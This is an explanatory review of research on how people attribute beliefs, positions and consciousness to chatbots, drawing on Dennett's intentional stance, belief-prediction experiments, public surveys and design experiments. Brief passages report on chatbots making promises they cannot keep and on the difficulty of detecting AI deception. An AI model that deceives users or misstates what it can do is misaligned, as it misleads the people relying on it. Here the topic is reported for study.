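# How users attribute beliefs and positions to chatbots, and when this misleads them

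## What does it mean to attribute a belief or a position to a chatbot?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. They run on large language models, systems that have learned to produce text by training on huge collections of it. Many users talk about chatbots as they would about a person, saying that the chatbot knows a fact or thinks a plan is risky. Psychologists call this mind attribution, which means treating something as having mental states such as knowing, wanting, feeling or judging. Anthropomorphism is a wider term that covers attributing human characteristics of any kind, so someone who gives a chatbot a name and a gender anthropomorphises it even if they don't think it has a mind.

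Suppose a user asks whether a medicine is safe with alcohol, and the chatbot replies "I think so". The user may infer that the chatbot knows about the medicine, that it would give the same answer tomorrow, and that it is withholding nothing. People seldom have reason to consider these inferences separately when they talk to a pharmacist, but with a chatbot any one of them can be wrong while the other two are right. A model that learned a mistake from its training text may repeat it consistently and without withholding anything. Another may give a correct and complete answer today and the opposite answer tomorrow. A chatbot on a pharmacy's website may be correct and consistent but omit that the answer changes at higher doses, because the company has instructed it not to discuss doses.

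Detecting each of these failures takes a different comparison. An error is a mismatch between the answer and the facts, which users can find by checking a leaflet or asking a pharmacist. To find an inconsistency, users have to ask twice and compare the answers, and even then they may not know which one to reject. An evasive answer appears to respond but avoids the question or withholds relevant information. Users can detect this, if at all, by comparing the answer with the question.

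Deception is harder to establish because it depends on what the model believes, which nobody can look up. As Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, deception requires *knowingly* misleading someone, so anyone who accuses a chatbot of it has already ascribed a belief to it. The same false sentence about the medicine is an error if the model has the fact wrong and may be a deception if it has the fact right. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that, in practice, a change of context easily alters what a model appears to believe, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role in it.

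### Ascribing beliefs in order to predict

People who say that a chatbot "thinks" something do not all mean it literally. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, separates ironic attributions, like those a reader makes about characters in a novel, from unironic ones, which the person would sincerely endorse if asked. Shevlin acknowledges that many users fall somewhere in between or are unsure themselves.

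One can also attribute a belief to a machine without taking a view on whether it has a mind. *Intentional Systems*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), illustrates this with a chess-playing computer. An opponent could try to predict the computer's next move by tracing its electrical state through its circuits (the physical stance), which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The opponent could instead read the program and follow its instructions (the design stance), but the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to do this. The remaining option is to ask which move would be most rational, given the computer's goals and information. Dennett called this the intentional stance. The prediction is the same whether one calls the information "beliefs" or something more guarded, and on Dennett's account the decision to adopt the stance is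 pragmatic, neither right nor wrong in itself.

The method depends on assuming that the system is well designed for its goals, and Dennett called the resulting predictions precarious. He also noticed that when such a prediction about another person fails, people first suppose that the person had not heard or did not know something, and only much later doubt that the person is rational. A chatbot user who carries this habit over may well blame a contradiction on a badly worded question before wondering whether the chatbot had a settled view at all.

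Does the stance work on language models? Smolin and Wilder tested it on nine of them, with 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a given player in the hidden-role game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher score. For every case they put 16 questions to the model. Some asked for a probability, some for a decision, and some offered a bet at stated odds. They then supposed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision the assumed link was

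logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β > 0,

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Put plainly, a stronger belief can only make "yes" more likely. The value of β fixes how sharply the model switches from no to yes, and α and β together fix the level of belief at which it does so.

Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weak models were much less accurate. So ascribing a belief to a strong model is a good way to predict its answer to a related question. But the test consisted of one-shot problems with a yes-or-no unknown, and nobody argued with the model, so it does not show whether a belief would survive a challenge.

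*Asymmetric Communication (2026)* is more critical of the stance. Taking it toward a thermostat is a harmless shortcut, but language models write well enough that users keep taking it long after it has stopped being merely convenient, and go on to see empathy and concern in the models. This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's result, because a habit can predict answers well and still lead people to conclusions that the predictions do not support.

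### Positions, and who answers for them

Treating "I think so" as a position is a further step. A position is a claim or view that the listener attributes to the speaker and can hold them to later. If a pharmacist gives bad advice, the customer can go back, quote it and ask for an explanation. One long philosophical tradition defines assertion in this way, as committing oneself to the truth of what one says.

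Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots assert anything. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) sets out the objection that asserting involves deciding to say something that does or does not match what one believes. On this objection, it is far from obvious that a language model decides or believes anything. One reply is that if an airport loudspeaker announcement counts as an assertion when an employee makes it, it should also count when a computer plays the same words. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, consider both sides strong enough to call the matter a dilemma.

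Perhaps the commitment belongs to someone else. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) consider whether AI systems can produce proxy assertions on behalf of people, as a spokesperson does, and several philosophers have looked to a chatbot's owners to answer for what it says. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks this leaves a gap, because in conversation a speaker makes a commitment to a particular listener, and an owner who was never party to the exchange cannot simply take on that commitment. Löhr concludes that either chatbots do not really speak or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility. In the medicine case, the user can complain to the company, and may even win, but probably nobody there ever held a view on taking that medicine with that glass of wine.

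Researchers can measure the same problem in chatbots' promises. A chatbot that offers to remind someone tomorrow will not run again until that person writes, unless it has a tool for doing so. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave several models 293 follow-up requests. When the models had no such tool and the set-up didn't mention this, four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of their responses, and a frontier model failed in 4.4%. The frontier model avoided failing mainly by deferring or asking. Every model still made some promises without taking the step needed to keep them.

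### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model generates an answer about a medicine one word or piece of a word at a time, rather than looking it up in a list of verdicts. At each step, it uses the text so far to calculate how likely each candidate in its vocabulary is to come next. For example, "Yes" might get 50%, "I" 30%, and thousands of other candidates the rest. The software draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely candidates. If an answer happens to open with "Yes", the rest will probably justify a yes.

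Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning also varies by chance. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning. Two conversations that begin with identical text can therefore end with the model holding different beliefs, in Dennett's sense.

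The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a model to predict missing pieces of text across a very large body of human writing. At that stage, according to Shevlin, the model is prone to drift between voices and personalities. Developers then train it further to follow a conversation and to keep to one character, or persona, typically a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Such an assistant would say "I think so", and people have often written it, so training is enough to explain why the phrase appears. Shevlin therefore advises caution about what models report of their own minds. For example, when the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop, the model announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

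The text that goes into the calculation also includes more than the user's question. The company that deploys the chatbot usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that shapes the answers and that the user normally does not see. The text also includes the conversation so far, with any hints about the answer the user hopes for. Some products add notes saved from earlier conversations. Otherwise, Shevlin notes, whatever a model picks up from a user lasts only as long as the conversation. Tomorrow's reply about the medicine will come from a new calculation on a text that may differ from today's, and the company may have changed the model by then. The two replies may still agree, since the same training usually lies behind both, but it takes experiments to find out how often they do.

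Some critics take a description like this to show that talk of belief is a mistake, because the system is "just" predicting words. Shevlin answers that almost any complex information processor, including the human brain, can be described at several levels, and that describing its procedure does not rule out describing it in terms of beliefs. But Shevlin concedes that concepts such as nausea or pain seem tied to particular bodily mechanisms, whereas belief depends mostly on patterns of behaviour and so applies more plausibly to a machine. This seems right, and it suggests that a user has better grounds for crediting a chatbot with information about a medicine than with worry about the patient.

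### Three theories of why people do this

Users evidently make that distinction, at least roughly. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey asked about one capacity, such as feeling pain or planning, or about one personal judgement. The ratings of 18 capacities fell along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, joy and consciousness. Agency included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. People thought a character deserved more punishment for causing a death if they rated it higher on agency (a correlation of 0.82), and they were more reluctant to harm it if they rated it higher on experience (0.85).

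Researchers who study language models often use the term "intelligence" where Gray and colleagues used "agency". Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), for example, separate attributions of intelligence from attributions of experience in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. The number of dimensions is disputed. A later set of four studies, whose abstract Bownds (2017) reproduces, found three clusters, which the researchers named body, heart and mind. The 2007 results matter more for chatbots because characters that people rated high on thought also tended to rate high on memory and self-control. A user who goes from "it thinks" to "it will remember what it told me" is following a pattern that held for familiar kinds of mind, but a chatbot can produce impressive reasoning and have no record of yesterday's conversation.

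Other researchers hold that people respond socially to machines without believing anything about their minds. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people applied social rules to computers, including politeness and gender stereotypes. In the best-known experiment, from 1994, a computer tutored students and praised its own performance. Students who then rated it on the same machine gave it an average of 5.6, as if to be polite, while those who rated it on an identical machine next door gave it 4.5. Each group had about ten people. When Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people, both groups averaged 5.7. Heyselaar suspects that the effect occurs only while a technology is new, though today's participants may also have assumed that the two computers were connected and been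 polite to both. The replication used a desktop computer that avoided the word "I", so it doesn't settle whether people respond this way to a fluent chatbot.

In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed that people anthropomorphise more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to fit what they are dealing with, when they want to understand and predict its behaviour, and when they want social contact. The user with the medicine question plausibly meets at least the first two conditions, because the reply reads like a person's and its meaning matters a good deal to the user.

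These theories disagree about how aware people are of what they are doing, and researchers measure explicit and implicit attribution separately. Explicit attribution is deliberate, so researchers can ask about it directly in a questionnaire. Implicit attribution happens without awareness, so they have to infer it from what people do or how they explain things. Lee and Hahn (2024), in *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, measured both in 137 people who had just talked with a scripted chatbot named Allen. When asked whether Allen could, for example, think by itself or feel pain, participants averaged 2.9 on a seven-point scale, below the neutral point. They then read a cartoon in which Allen receives an unwanted present and claims to like it. When asked why Allen did this, 83 of the 137 gave a mental reason, for instance that Allen did not want to hurt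 the giver's feelings.

The gap is suggestive, but the two measures are not directly comparable. The questionnaire averaged answers about thinking with answers about pain and fear, which few people attribute to a machine, while a story about a white lie strongly prompts people to supply a motive. Some of those 83 may also have been speaking ironically, in Shevlin's sense. We also can't assume that people always start by seeing a mind and then correct themselves. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds to robots* (Baker, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites recent findings that some people hesitate at first to attribute a mind to a machine and become more willing after more thought.

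## How many people attribute a mind or beliefs to chatbots?

In Colombatto and Fleming's *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), 300 US adults rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly has none) to 100 (clearly has some). Of these, 67% chose a number above 1, which is the source of the widely reported figure that two in three Americans think ChatGPT may be conscious.

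So the 67% are the people who did not rule out consciousness, and someone who answered 2 counts the same as someone who answered 100. The meaning of a low number is also unclear. A person who answers 6 may think ChatGPT is very slightly conscious, or may be almost certain that it isn't conscious at all. Low numbers are common. When Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked 410 Americans the same question in 2024, 57% answered above 1, but the median answer was 6.

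Coverage of the survey overstated its findings. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reported that most people believe these models have conscious experiences just like humans. The University of Waterloo quoted Colombatto, who works there, as saying that for most of the public AI consciousness is "already a reality". The survey counted every answer above 1, so it can't support either statement.

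The result also holds in Poland. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* surveyed 1,736 people there using a 1-to-100 scale, and 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. Older and more educated respondents were slightly more sceptical, and right-leaning respondents were slightly less so.

Far fewer people attribute a mind to chatbots when asked a plain question. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) cites a nationally representative US survey by Anthis and colleagues, which defined sentience as the capacity to have positive and negative experiences. In that survey, 10% of respondents believed that ChatGPT was sentient, and 20% believed that at least some existing AI was. When the same survey series ran again at the end of 2024, 17% of 1,099 respondents thought that sentient robots or AIs already existed, 45% thought not, and 38% were not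 sure (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes Compared to a Nationally Representative Sample*).

The "not sure" group may explain much of the disagreement between surveys. Someone who is unsure would presumably pick a number above 1 on a 100-point scale. Adding the 38% to the 17% gives 55%, close to the 57% from the same year. The match could be a coincidence, since one question was about ChatGPT and the other about any AI. Still, it suggests that the surveys may reflect much the same public opinion, with a minority believing that a machine is conscious and a larger group not ruling it out.

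*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* starts from the claim that most people think ChatGPT lacks consciousness. Across five experiments, 3,455 participants imagined future AI systems, some of them indistinguishable from humans. On average, they rated even the most advanced systems about as conscious as an ant, but many participants gave those systems very low ratings and many others gave very high ones.

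Survey results also depend on where researchers recruit participants. Pauketat and colleagues gave the same survey to 1,510 Americans on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and only 11% thought that sentient AI existed. Of these participants, 64% had conversed with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the nationally representative sample. Several studies in this section recruited through Prolific, so they may understate how many Americans see a mind in a chatbot.

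### Ratings after a live conversation

Much higher figures come from people who had just talked to a chatbot. In the first study in Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues' *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement and Trust Globally* (2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for about four minutes in their own language about everyday subjects such as food. The chats took place between August and October 2024. The researchers told participants that they were talking to a chatbot and instructed the model not to claim human characteristics.

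Participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales, such as one from "completely machine-like" to "completely humanlike". 68% rated it 4 or 5 for being humanlike, 90% for intelligence, 78% for empathy and 75% for consciousness.

The 75% is a far stronger result than the similar figures of 67% in the United States and 74% in Poland, because it includes only people who answered above the midpoint. By that standard, fewer than half of the 410 Americans in the 2024 survey would have counted as calling ChatGPT conscious, since half of them answered 6 or less out of 100.

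Contact with the chatbot probably explains some of the difference. Ladak and colleagues showed 975 Americans a picture and a two-sentence description of each thing they rated. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for pleasure and pain no differently from a rock's, and its capacity for planning and self-control above a rock's but below an ant's. Ladak and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing just three prompts and its replies.

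But the two studies differ in other ways. Each of Ladak and colleagues' participants rated 13 things from a list that included a toddler, a chimpanzee and a cat, and a chatbot may well seem to have less of a mind when people rate it alongside humans and animals. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants rated only the chatbot they had just used. Some may have been describing how it came across, as one might call a letter warm, without meaning that it thought or felt anything.

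Answers differed clearly between countries. On the five-point humanlike scale, participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil averaged 3.98, while those in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea averaged 3.29. The first six countries supplied 600 of the 1,100 participants, so the overall percentages depend on which countries the researchers included and are not worldwide estimates. Translation may also have affected the answers, because the everyday meaning of words for "conscious" varies somewhat between languages.

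It is less clear whether using chatbots makes people more inclined to see a mind in them. Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it, but Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant difference in anthropomorphism between heavier and lighter users of AI. The link in the first survey could also exist because people who find ChatGPT more like a person choose to use it more.

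Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also asked participants to explain in their own words what made the chatbot seem human or not. The most common topics were how the conversation flowed (32.1% of participants), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24.4%) and how fast it replied (22.5%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

When asked directly, 75% of people called a chatbot conscious, but almost none of them brought it up unprompted. One reason is that they were asked to list things they had noticed, and people don't notice consciousness the way they notice a slow reply. People also mentioned other attributes much less often than they endorsed them. Although 90% rated the chatbot intelligent, only 8.8% mentioned intelligence, and 78% rated it empathetic while 5.5% mentioned empathy. The drop for consciousness is much steeper, though. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suspect that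 asking about such a trait can itself lead people to endorse it. If so, the 75% figure reflects what people will agree to when a researcher raises the subject, and is little evidence of what they have in mind while they chat.

### Knowing without feeling

Surveys that ask about many capacities separately have more consistent results, with people rating chatbots fairly high on intelligence and very low on experience. In the 2024 survey by Colombatto and colleagues, participants rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as reasoning, planning and knowing, and ten related to experience, such as fear, guilt and happiness. The average rating was 59.4 for intelligence and 12.3 for experience.

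In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap when 470 US participants rated language models on 40 capacities using a seven-point scale. Most participants had first watched a short video about language models. The average ratings were 4.60 for cognitive capacities, 1.75 for emotional ones and 1.12 for physiological ones.

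The high ratings for empathy after a live chat don't necessarily conflict with this, because a user can appreciate a reply's empathetic wording without supposing that the chatbot feels anything. A question about whether ChatGPT is capable of guilt is harder to interpret as being only about wording.

For a user deciding whether to trust a chatbot's answer about a medicine, knowing matters more than feeling. Knowing is among the capacities that people rate highly in chatbots, but believing may not be. In Chen and colleagues' data, "knowing things" grouped with the cognitive capacities, while "holding beliefs" grouped with the emotional ones. This is odd if, as many philosophers think, nobody can know something without believing it. Participants may have taken "knowing" to mean having information stored, as an encyclopedia does, and "holding beliefs" to mean having convictions. If so, a user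 who says that a chatbot knows the answer doesn't necessarily think it has a view of its own.

### Change over time

The few comparisons over time suggest that attribution declined slightly, at least up to 2025. In Colombatto and Fleming's survey, 33% of participants gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness. Thirteen months later, in the 2024 survey by Colombatto and colleagues, 43% did. The later participants also did a task in which they received advice supposedly from ChatGPT, but this is unlikely to explain the lower ratings, because those who did the task before the rating gave, if anything, higher ratings than those who did it afterwards.

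Chen and colleagues compared ratings of ten capacities in November 2024 and August 2025. The average rating for cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22 out of 7, even though the models improved over those nine months. The average for emotional capacities barely changed, from 2.14 to 2.19. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. That could well include seeing it make mistakes. But the two rounds used different people, screened in one round by their knowledge of AI and in the other by how often they used language models, so some of the change may come from who took part.

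In the surveys that asked whether any existing AI is sentient, the share of people who said yes fell from 20% to 17%, which is too small a change to draw much of a conclusion from.

All of these results may be out of date. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 44% had heard a lot about chatbots by February 2026, up from 28% in August 2024. About half still did not use them. So many people who answered the earlier surveys were probably judging ChatGPT by what they had heard about it. Those who have started using a chatbot since then have used more capable models than the ones in these studies.

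### Beliefs, lies and opinions

Few studies directly examine whether people think machines believe things, assert them or hold opinions. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems lack them. We would expect this from people taking Dennett's intentional stance. A questionnaire about whether chatbots have beliefs could miss this pattern.

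Researchers have looked more closely at whether people think machines can lie, mostly with robots. Accusing a machine of lying implies that it has a belief. *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021), a study with 399 participants, found that ordinary people ascribed an intention to deceive to a robot and were about as willing to call a robot's deceptive statement a lie as a human's.

People also judge some of these lies more harshly than others. Gillham (2024), in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, describes a study in which participants judged three scenarios involving deceptive robots. They accepted a robot that lied about the world to spare someone pain, but not one that lied about its own capabilities. A chatbot that promises a reminder it cannot send resembles the robot they rejected. However, the scenarios presented the robots as deceptive from the start, so participants did not face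 the chatbot user's problem of working out whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake.

Judgments of moral responsibility are another indirect measure of whether people attribute positions to a chatbot. Ladak and colleagues asked how wrong it would be for each entity on their list to harm a person, and how much moral responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome. ChatGPT's average score across the two questions was about the same as a cat's and well below a corporation's. People who see ChatGPT as having little responsibility may expect the company behind it to answer for bad advice, but the study did not ask about advice or anything else a chatbot had said.

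Most of the other studies measure whether people attribute a mind to chatbots, and only indirectly whether they attribute positions. In the survey by Colombatto and colleagues, the items closest to holding a position are considering, choosing, deciding and memory, which all belong to the intelligence group, where the average was 59.4. Someone who thinks that ChatGPT considers a question, decides on an answer and remembers it would plausibly expect the same answer next week. But none of these surveys asked people whether they expected that, or whether they would feel entitled to an explanation if the answer changed.

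## What makes people see a mind in a chatbot?

Surveys can measure how much of a mind people see in chatbots, but they can't show what causes that impression. To find that out, researchers have to change one feature of a chatbot, keep everything else the same and compare people's ratings. Few studies have done this. Most have instead changed several features at once or compared texts that already differed in many ways.

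### The chatbot's own words

*A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies 19 types of wording that could make a chatbot seem human, based on 395 examples of output that someone had described as humanlike or harmful. The examples range from the companion chatbot Replika telling a user that it was in love to a routine apology before refusing a request. Another chatbot began its denial of "sinister intentions" with "Haha". DeVrio and colleagues point out that all language is fundamentally human, so it may be impossible to write a reply without any such cues. They did not test whether any of the 19 types changes what readers believe.

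Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) tested people, but with many cues at once, in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They first counted how often 14 humanlike behaviours appeared in conversations between four chatbots from 2024 and a model playing the user. All four chatbots used first-person pronouns in more than half of their messages and validated the user in more than half. Most of the behaviours usually first appeared after the opening reply, so a study that shows people a single reply would miss many of them.

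Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 people talk with either a highly or a minimally humanlike chatbot. Those who talked with the highly humanlike one saw it as more like a person, on both direct and indirect measures. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also increased anthropomorphism by changing a chatbot's design. This is good evidence that a chatbot's behaviour affects how people see it, but the behaviours changed together, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

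*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of a chatbot using the word "I". In the experiment, 2,165 US adults put 20 set questions to what looked like a chatbot and received prewritten answers. Every answer began "Here's what I found" for about half of the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the rest. About half of each group also heard a synthetic voice read the answers aloud. Participants then rated the system on five qualities, including awareness and authenticity, for a total score of up to 25.

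The use of "I" had no detectable effect on this score. The voice raised it by about 0.7 of a point, or roughly a sixth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. Both figures assume the usual statistical coding. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used the same two changes to compare four generations among 1,530 adults. According to Google Research's summary, the voice raised scores consistently across the generations, and "I" again had no general effect.

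But this was a weak test of first-person language. The pronoun appeared only in an opening phrase that participants saw 20 times, and Cohn and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored it. "Here's what I found" also reports a search result rather than expressing a judgement, as "I think so" does. The experiments suggest that the pronoun alone has little effect, but they don't show whether "I think" makes users more likely to believe a chatbot has a view about a medicine.

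### Fluency, self-reflection and emotion

For these three features the most detailed evidence is correlational. Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, took 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024. Three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features. Then 123 adults in South Korea read all the passages and rated, also from 1 to 5, how conscious the AI seemed in each. For every participant separately, Kang and colleagues fitted an equation of this form:

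rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁ · self-reflection + *b*₂ · emotion + *b*₃ · knowledge + … + *b*₈ · fluency

A positive *b* means that the participant rated passages with more of that feature higher, other features being equal. The equation predicted ratings better than chance for 82 of the 123 participants. Self-reflection reliably predicted ratings for 39 of them and emotion for 35, and both mostly raised ratings. Knowledge reliably predicted ratings for 39 and mostly lowered ratings. So even the strongest cues had a detectable influence on fewer than a third of all participants.

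Fluency had no consistent effect. When Kang and colleagues grouped participants by which features influenced them, one of the seven groups saw more consciousness in the more fluent passages and another saw less. This counts against the idea that fluent language is enough to make people see a conscious mind. But Claude 3 Opus wrote all 99 passages, so the study compared good prose with slightly better prose and didn't test clumsy prose. Fluency may also matter more for seeming human than for seeming conscious, since Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants often mentioned the flow of the conversation.

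The result for self-reflection is stronger, but Kang and colleagues compared passages on different subjects rather than versions of the same passage with and without self-reflection. A passage in which Claude examines its own inner states is more likely to be about consciousness, so participants may have been responding to the subject as much as to the self-reflection.

The result is also little evidence about ordinary self-doubt. Kang and colleagues defined self-reflection as recognising oneself as a distinct entity and gaining insight into one's internal states. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues, 2026) also counts "I might be wrong" as a sign of self-reflection that makes people see an inner life. But a chatbot that doubts its answer about a medicine is talking about the medicine, and may not seem any more conscious.

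Chiarella and colleagues propose that language, reasoning and self-reflection work as a gate. Once people notice these abilities, they readily infer feelings as well, and without them, people discount other evidence of feelings. This would explain why people are reluctant to attribute feelings to an octopus, which seeks out pain relief but can't talk about pain, yet readily attribute them to a chatbot that talks about pain well. They have not yet tested this theory. Kang and colleagues' finding on self-reflection fits it, but their findings on fluency and knowledge fit less well, since a fluent and well-informed passage should also lead people to infer feelings.

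Knowledge makes an AI seem less conscious, perhaps because a passage full of facts resembles an encyclopedia entry, which readers don't associate with anyone's inner life. Participants rated consciousness, not intelligence, so the same passages may well have made Claude seem more intelligent. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, similarly found across more than 2,000 interactions that competence predicted how much people trusted a model and how useful they found it, but not how humanlike it seemed. Warmth and cognitive empathy, the ability to grasp what someone else is thinking or feeling, predicted all three.

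The two studies differ on empathy. Empathy was one of Kang and colleagues' eight features, but it did not stand out as a predictor of perceived consciousness. The AI's expression of its own emotions did. A reply such as "you sound worried about this" may make a chatbot seem humanlike, while "I'm worried about you" may also make it seem conscious. Neither study tested that pair of sentences, though doing so would be easy.

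### Exposure

Seeing what a chatbot can do, even briefly, makes people attribute more of a mind to it. Jacobs and colleagues first reported this in *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (2023). Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone extended the work in *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (2026), which describes four experiments with models including ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. Some participants read short examples of a chatbot's replies, and others talked with it themselves. Ratings of agency rose after exposure, and ratings of experience sometimes rose too.

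Reading the prepared examples sometimes had a larger effect than having a live conversation. One of the researchers suggests a reason in *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026), an article for Psychology Today. Left to themselves, many participants asked plain factual questions, as they would with a search engine, whereas the examples showed a wider range of abilities, including humour and creativity. If this is right, the effect depends on what people see the chatbot do rather than on exposure itself. This explanation would also fit Kang and colleagues' finding that factual passages make an AI seem less conscious.

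Seeing a chatbot make mistakes may have the opposite effect. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues gave participants eight factual questions and answers from a made-up chatbot. Half of the answers were wrong, and half (not always the same ones) contradicted themselves. Some participants did this before rating the mental capacities of language models, and others did it afterwards. Three quarters of the participants had first watched one of three videos, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions.

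Chen and colleagues' results are only tentative evidence that poor answers reduce the cognitive capacities people attribute to a chatbot. Among people who saw the companion video, those who did the task before rating averaged 5.41 out of 7 for cognitive capacities, compared with 5.83 for those who rated first. Among people who saw the tool video, the averages were 4.79 and 5.33. There was no reliable difference when the researchers pooled all the groups.

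These experiments were too short to show the effects of months of use. In Jacobs and colleagues' studies, people with more prior exposure to chatbots attributed more of a mind to them. Kang and colleagues also found that people who used chatbots more often thought Claude was more likely to be conscious (a correlation of 0.31). As with Colombatto and Fleming's similar result, using chatbots more could lead people to see a mind in them, or the reverse.

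### Does a predictable chatbot seem to have more of a mind?

Waytz and colleagues found in 2010 that people see more mind in machines that behave unpredictably. This fits the theory of Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, since people have more reason to try to understand an unpredictable machine. Although this research is older and concerns machines in general, it suggests that people don't credit a chatbot with beliefs simply because it behaves consistently, as a person with settled beliefs would.

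The two ideas may be compatible. Perhaps people see the most mind in behaviour that they can't predict mechanically but can make sense of in terms of goals, as with the moves of Dennett's chess computer. A thermostat is too easy to predict, and goals don't help explain the output of a random number generator. A good chatbot would fit the description well, because its next sentence is hard to guess but usually apt.

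Kang and colleagues provide a little evidence on chatbots. One of the eight features they studied was unexpectedness, meaning novel replies that connect ideas in ways a reader would not anticipate. It strongly raised perceived consciousness in one of the seven groups of participants. Surprise therefore seems to matter to some people, though here it came from original ideas and not from a chatbot contradicting itself.

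Chen and colleagues' question task included both contradictions and wrong answers. After it, two of the groups gave lower ratings for capacities such as reasoning and knowing things, but ratings for having free will, intentions and beliefs showed no such drop. Because of the wrong answers, we can't be sure that the contradictions lowered the ratings. Still, an inconsistent chatbot may come to seem less knowledgeable without seeming to have less of a will of its own. A user who gets different answers about the same medicine on different days might then conclude that the chatbot has changed its mind, when it may not have had a settled view.

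### How other people describe chatbots

People also learn about chatbots from advertisements, news stories and friends. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of such messages in their November 2024 survey. Before rating language models, 470 participants who were not AI experts watched either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long and based on one of Dennett's three stances. The machine video explained how a language model predicts the next word. The tool video suggested uses and gave tips. The companion video presented models as social partners and compared talking to one with talking to a close friend who cares.

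Those who watched the companion video gave the mental capacities an average rating of 2.76 out of 7, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. These averages somewhat understate the effect because they give equal weight to three categories of capacity, and ratings for one of them, physiological capacities such as getting hungry, did not change. Ratings for the other two were about half a point higher after the companion video, at 5.00 versus 4.47 for cognitive capacities and 2.15 versus 1.62 for emotional capacities. *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, an earlier report of the same experiment by Chen, Kim and colleagues, grouped the capacities differently and also found a gap of about half a point, with 3.37 for the companion video and between 2.80 and 2.90 for the other groups.

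To check whether participants were just repeating what the companion video had told them, Chen and colleagues removed the five capacities it mentioned, and the effect remained. It also appeared again nine months later with new participants. But participants gave their ratings straight after the video, so we don't know whether the effect lasts until they next use a chatbot.

The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings. Ratings of emotional capacities had little room to fall, since people who had not watched the companion video already averaged 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1. Ratings of cognitive capacities had plenty of room to fall, but an explanation of next-word prediction did not lower them. Viewers may have seen no conflict between predicting words and capacities such as doing computations or remembering things.

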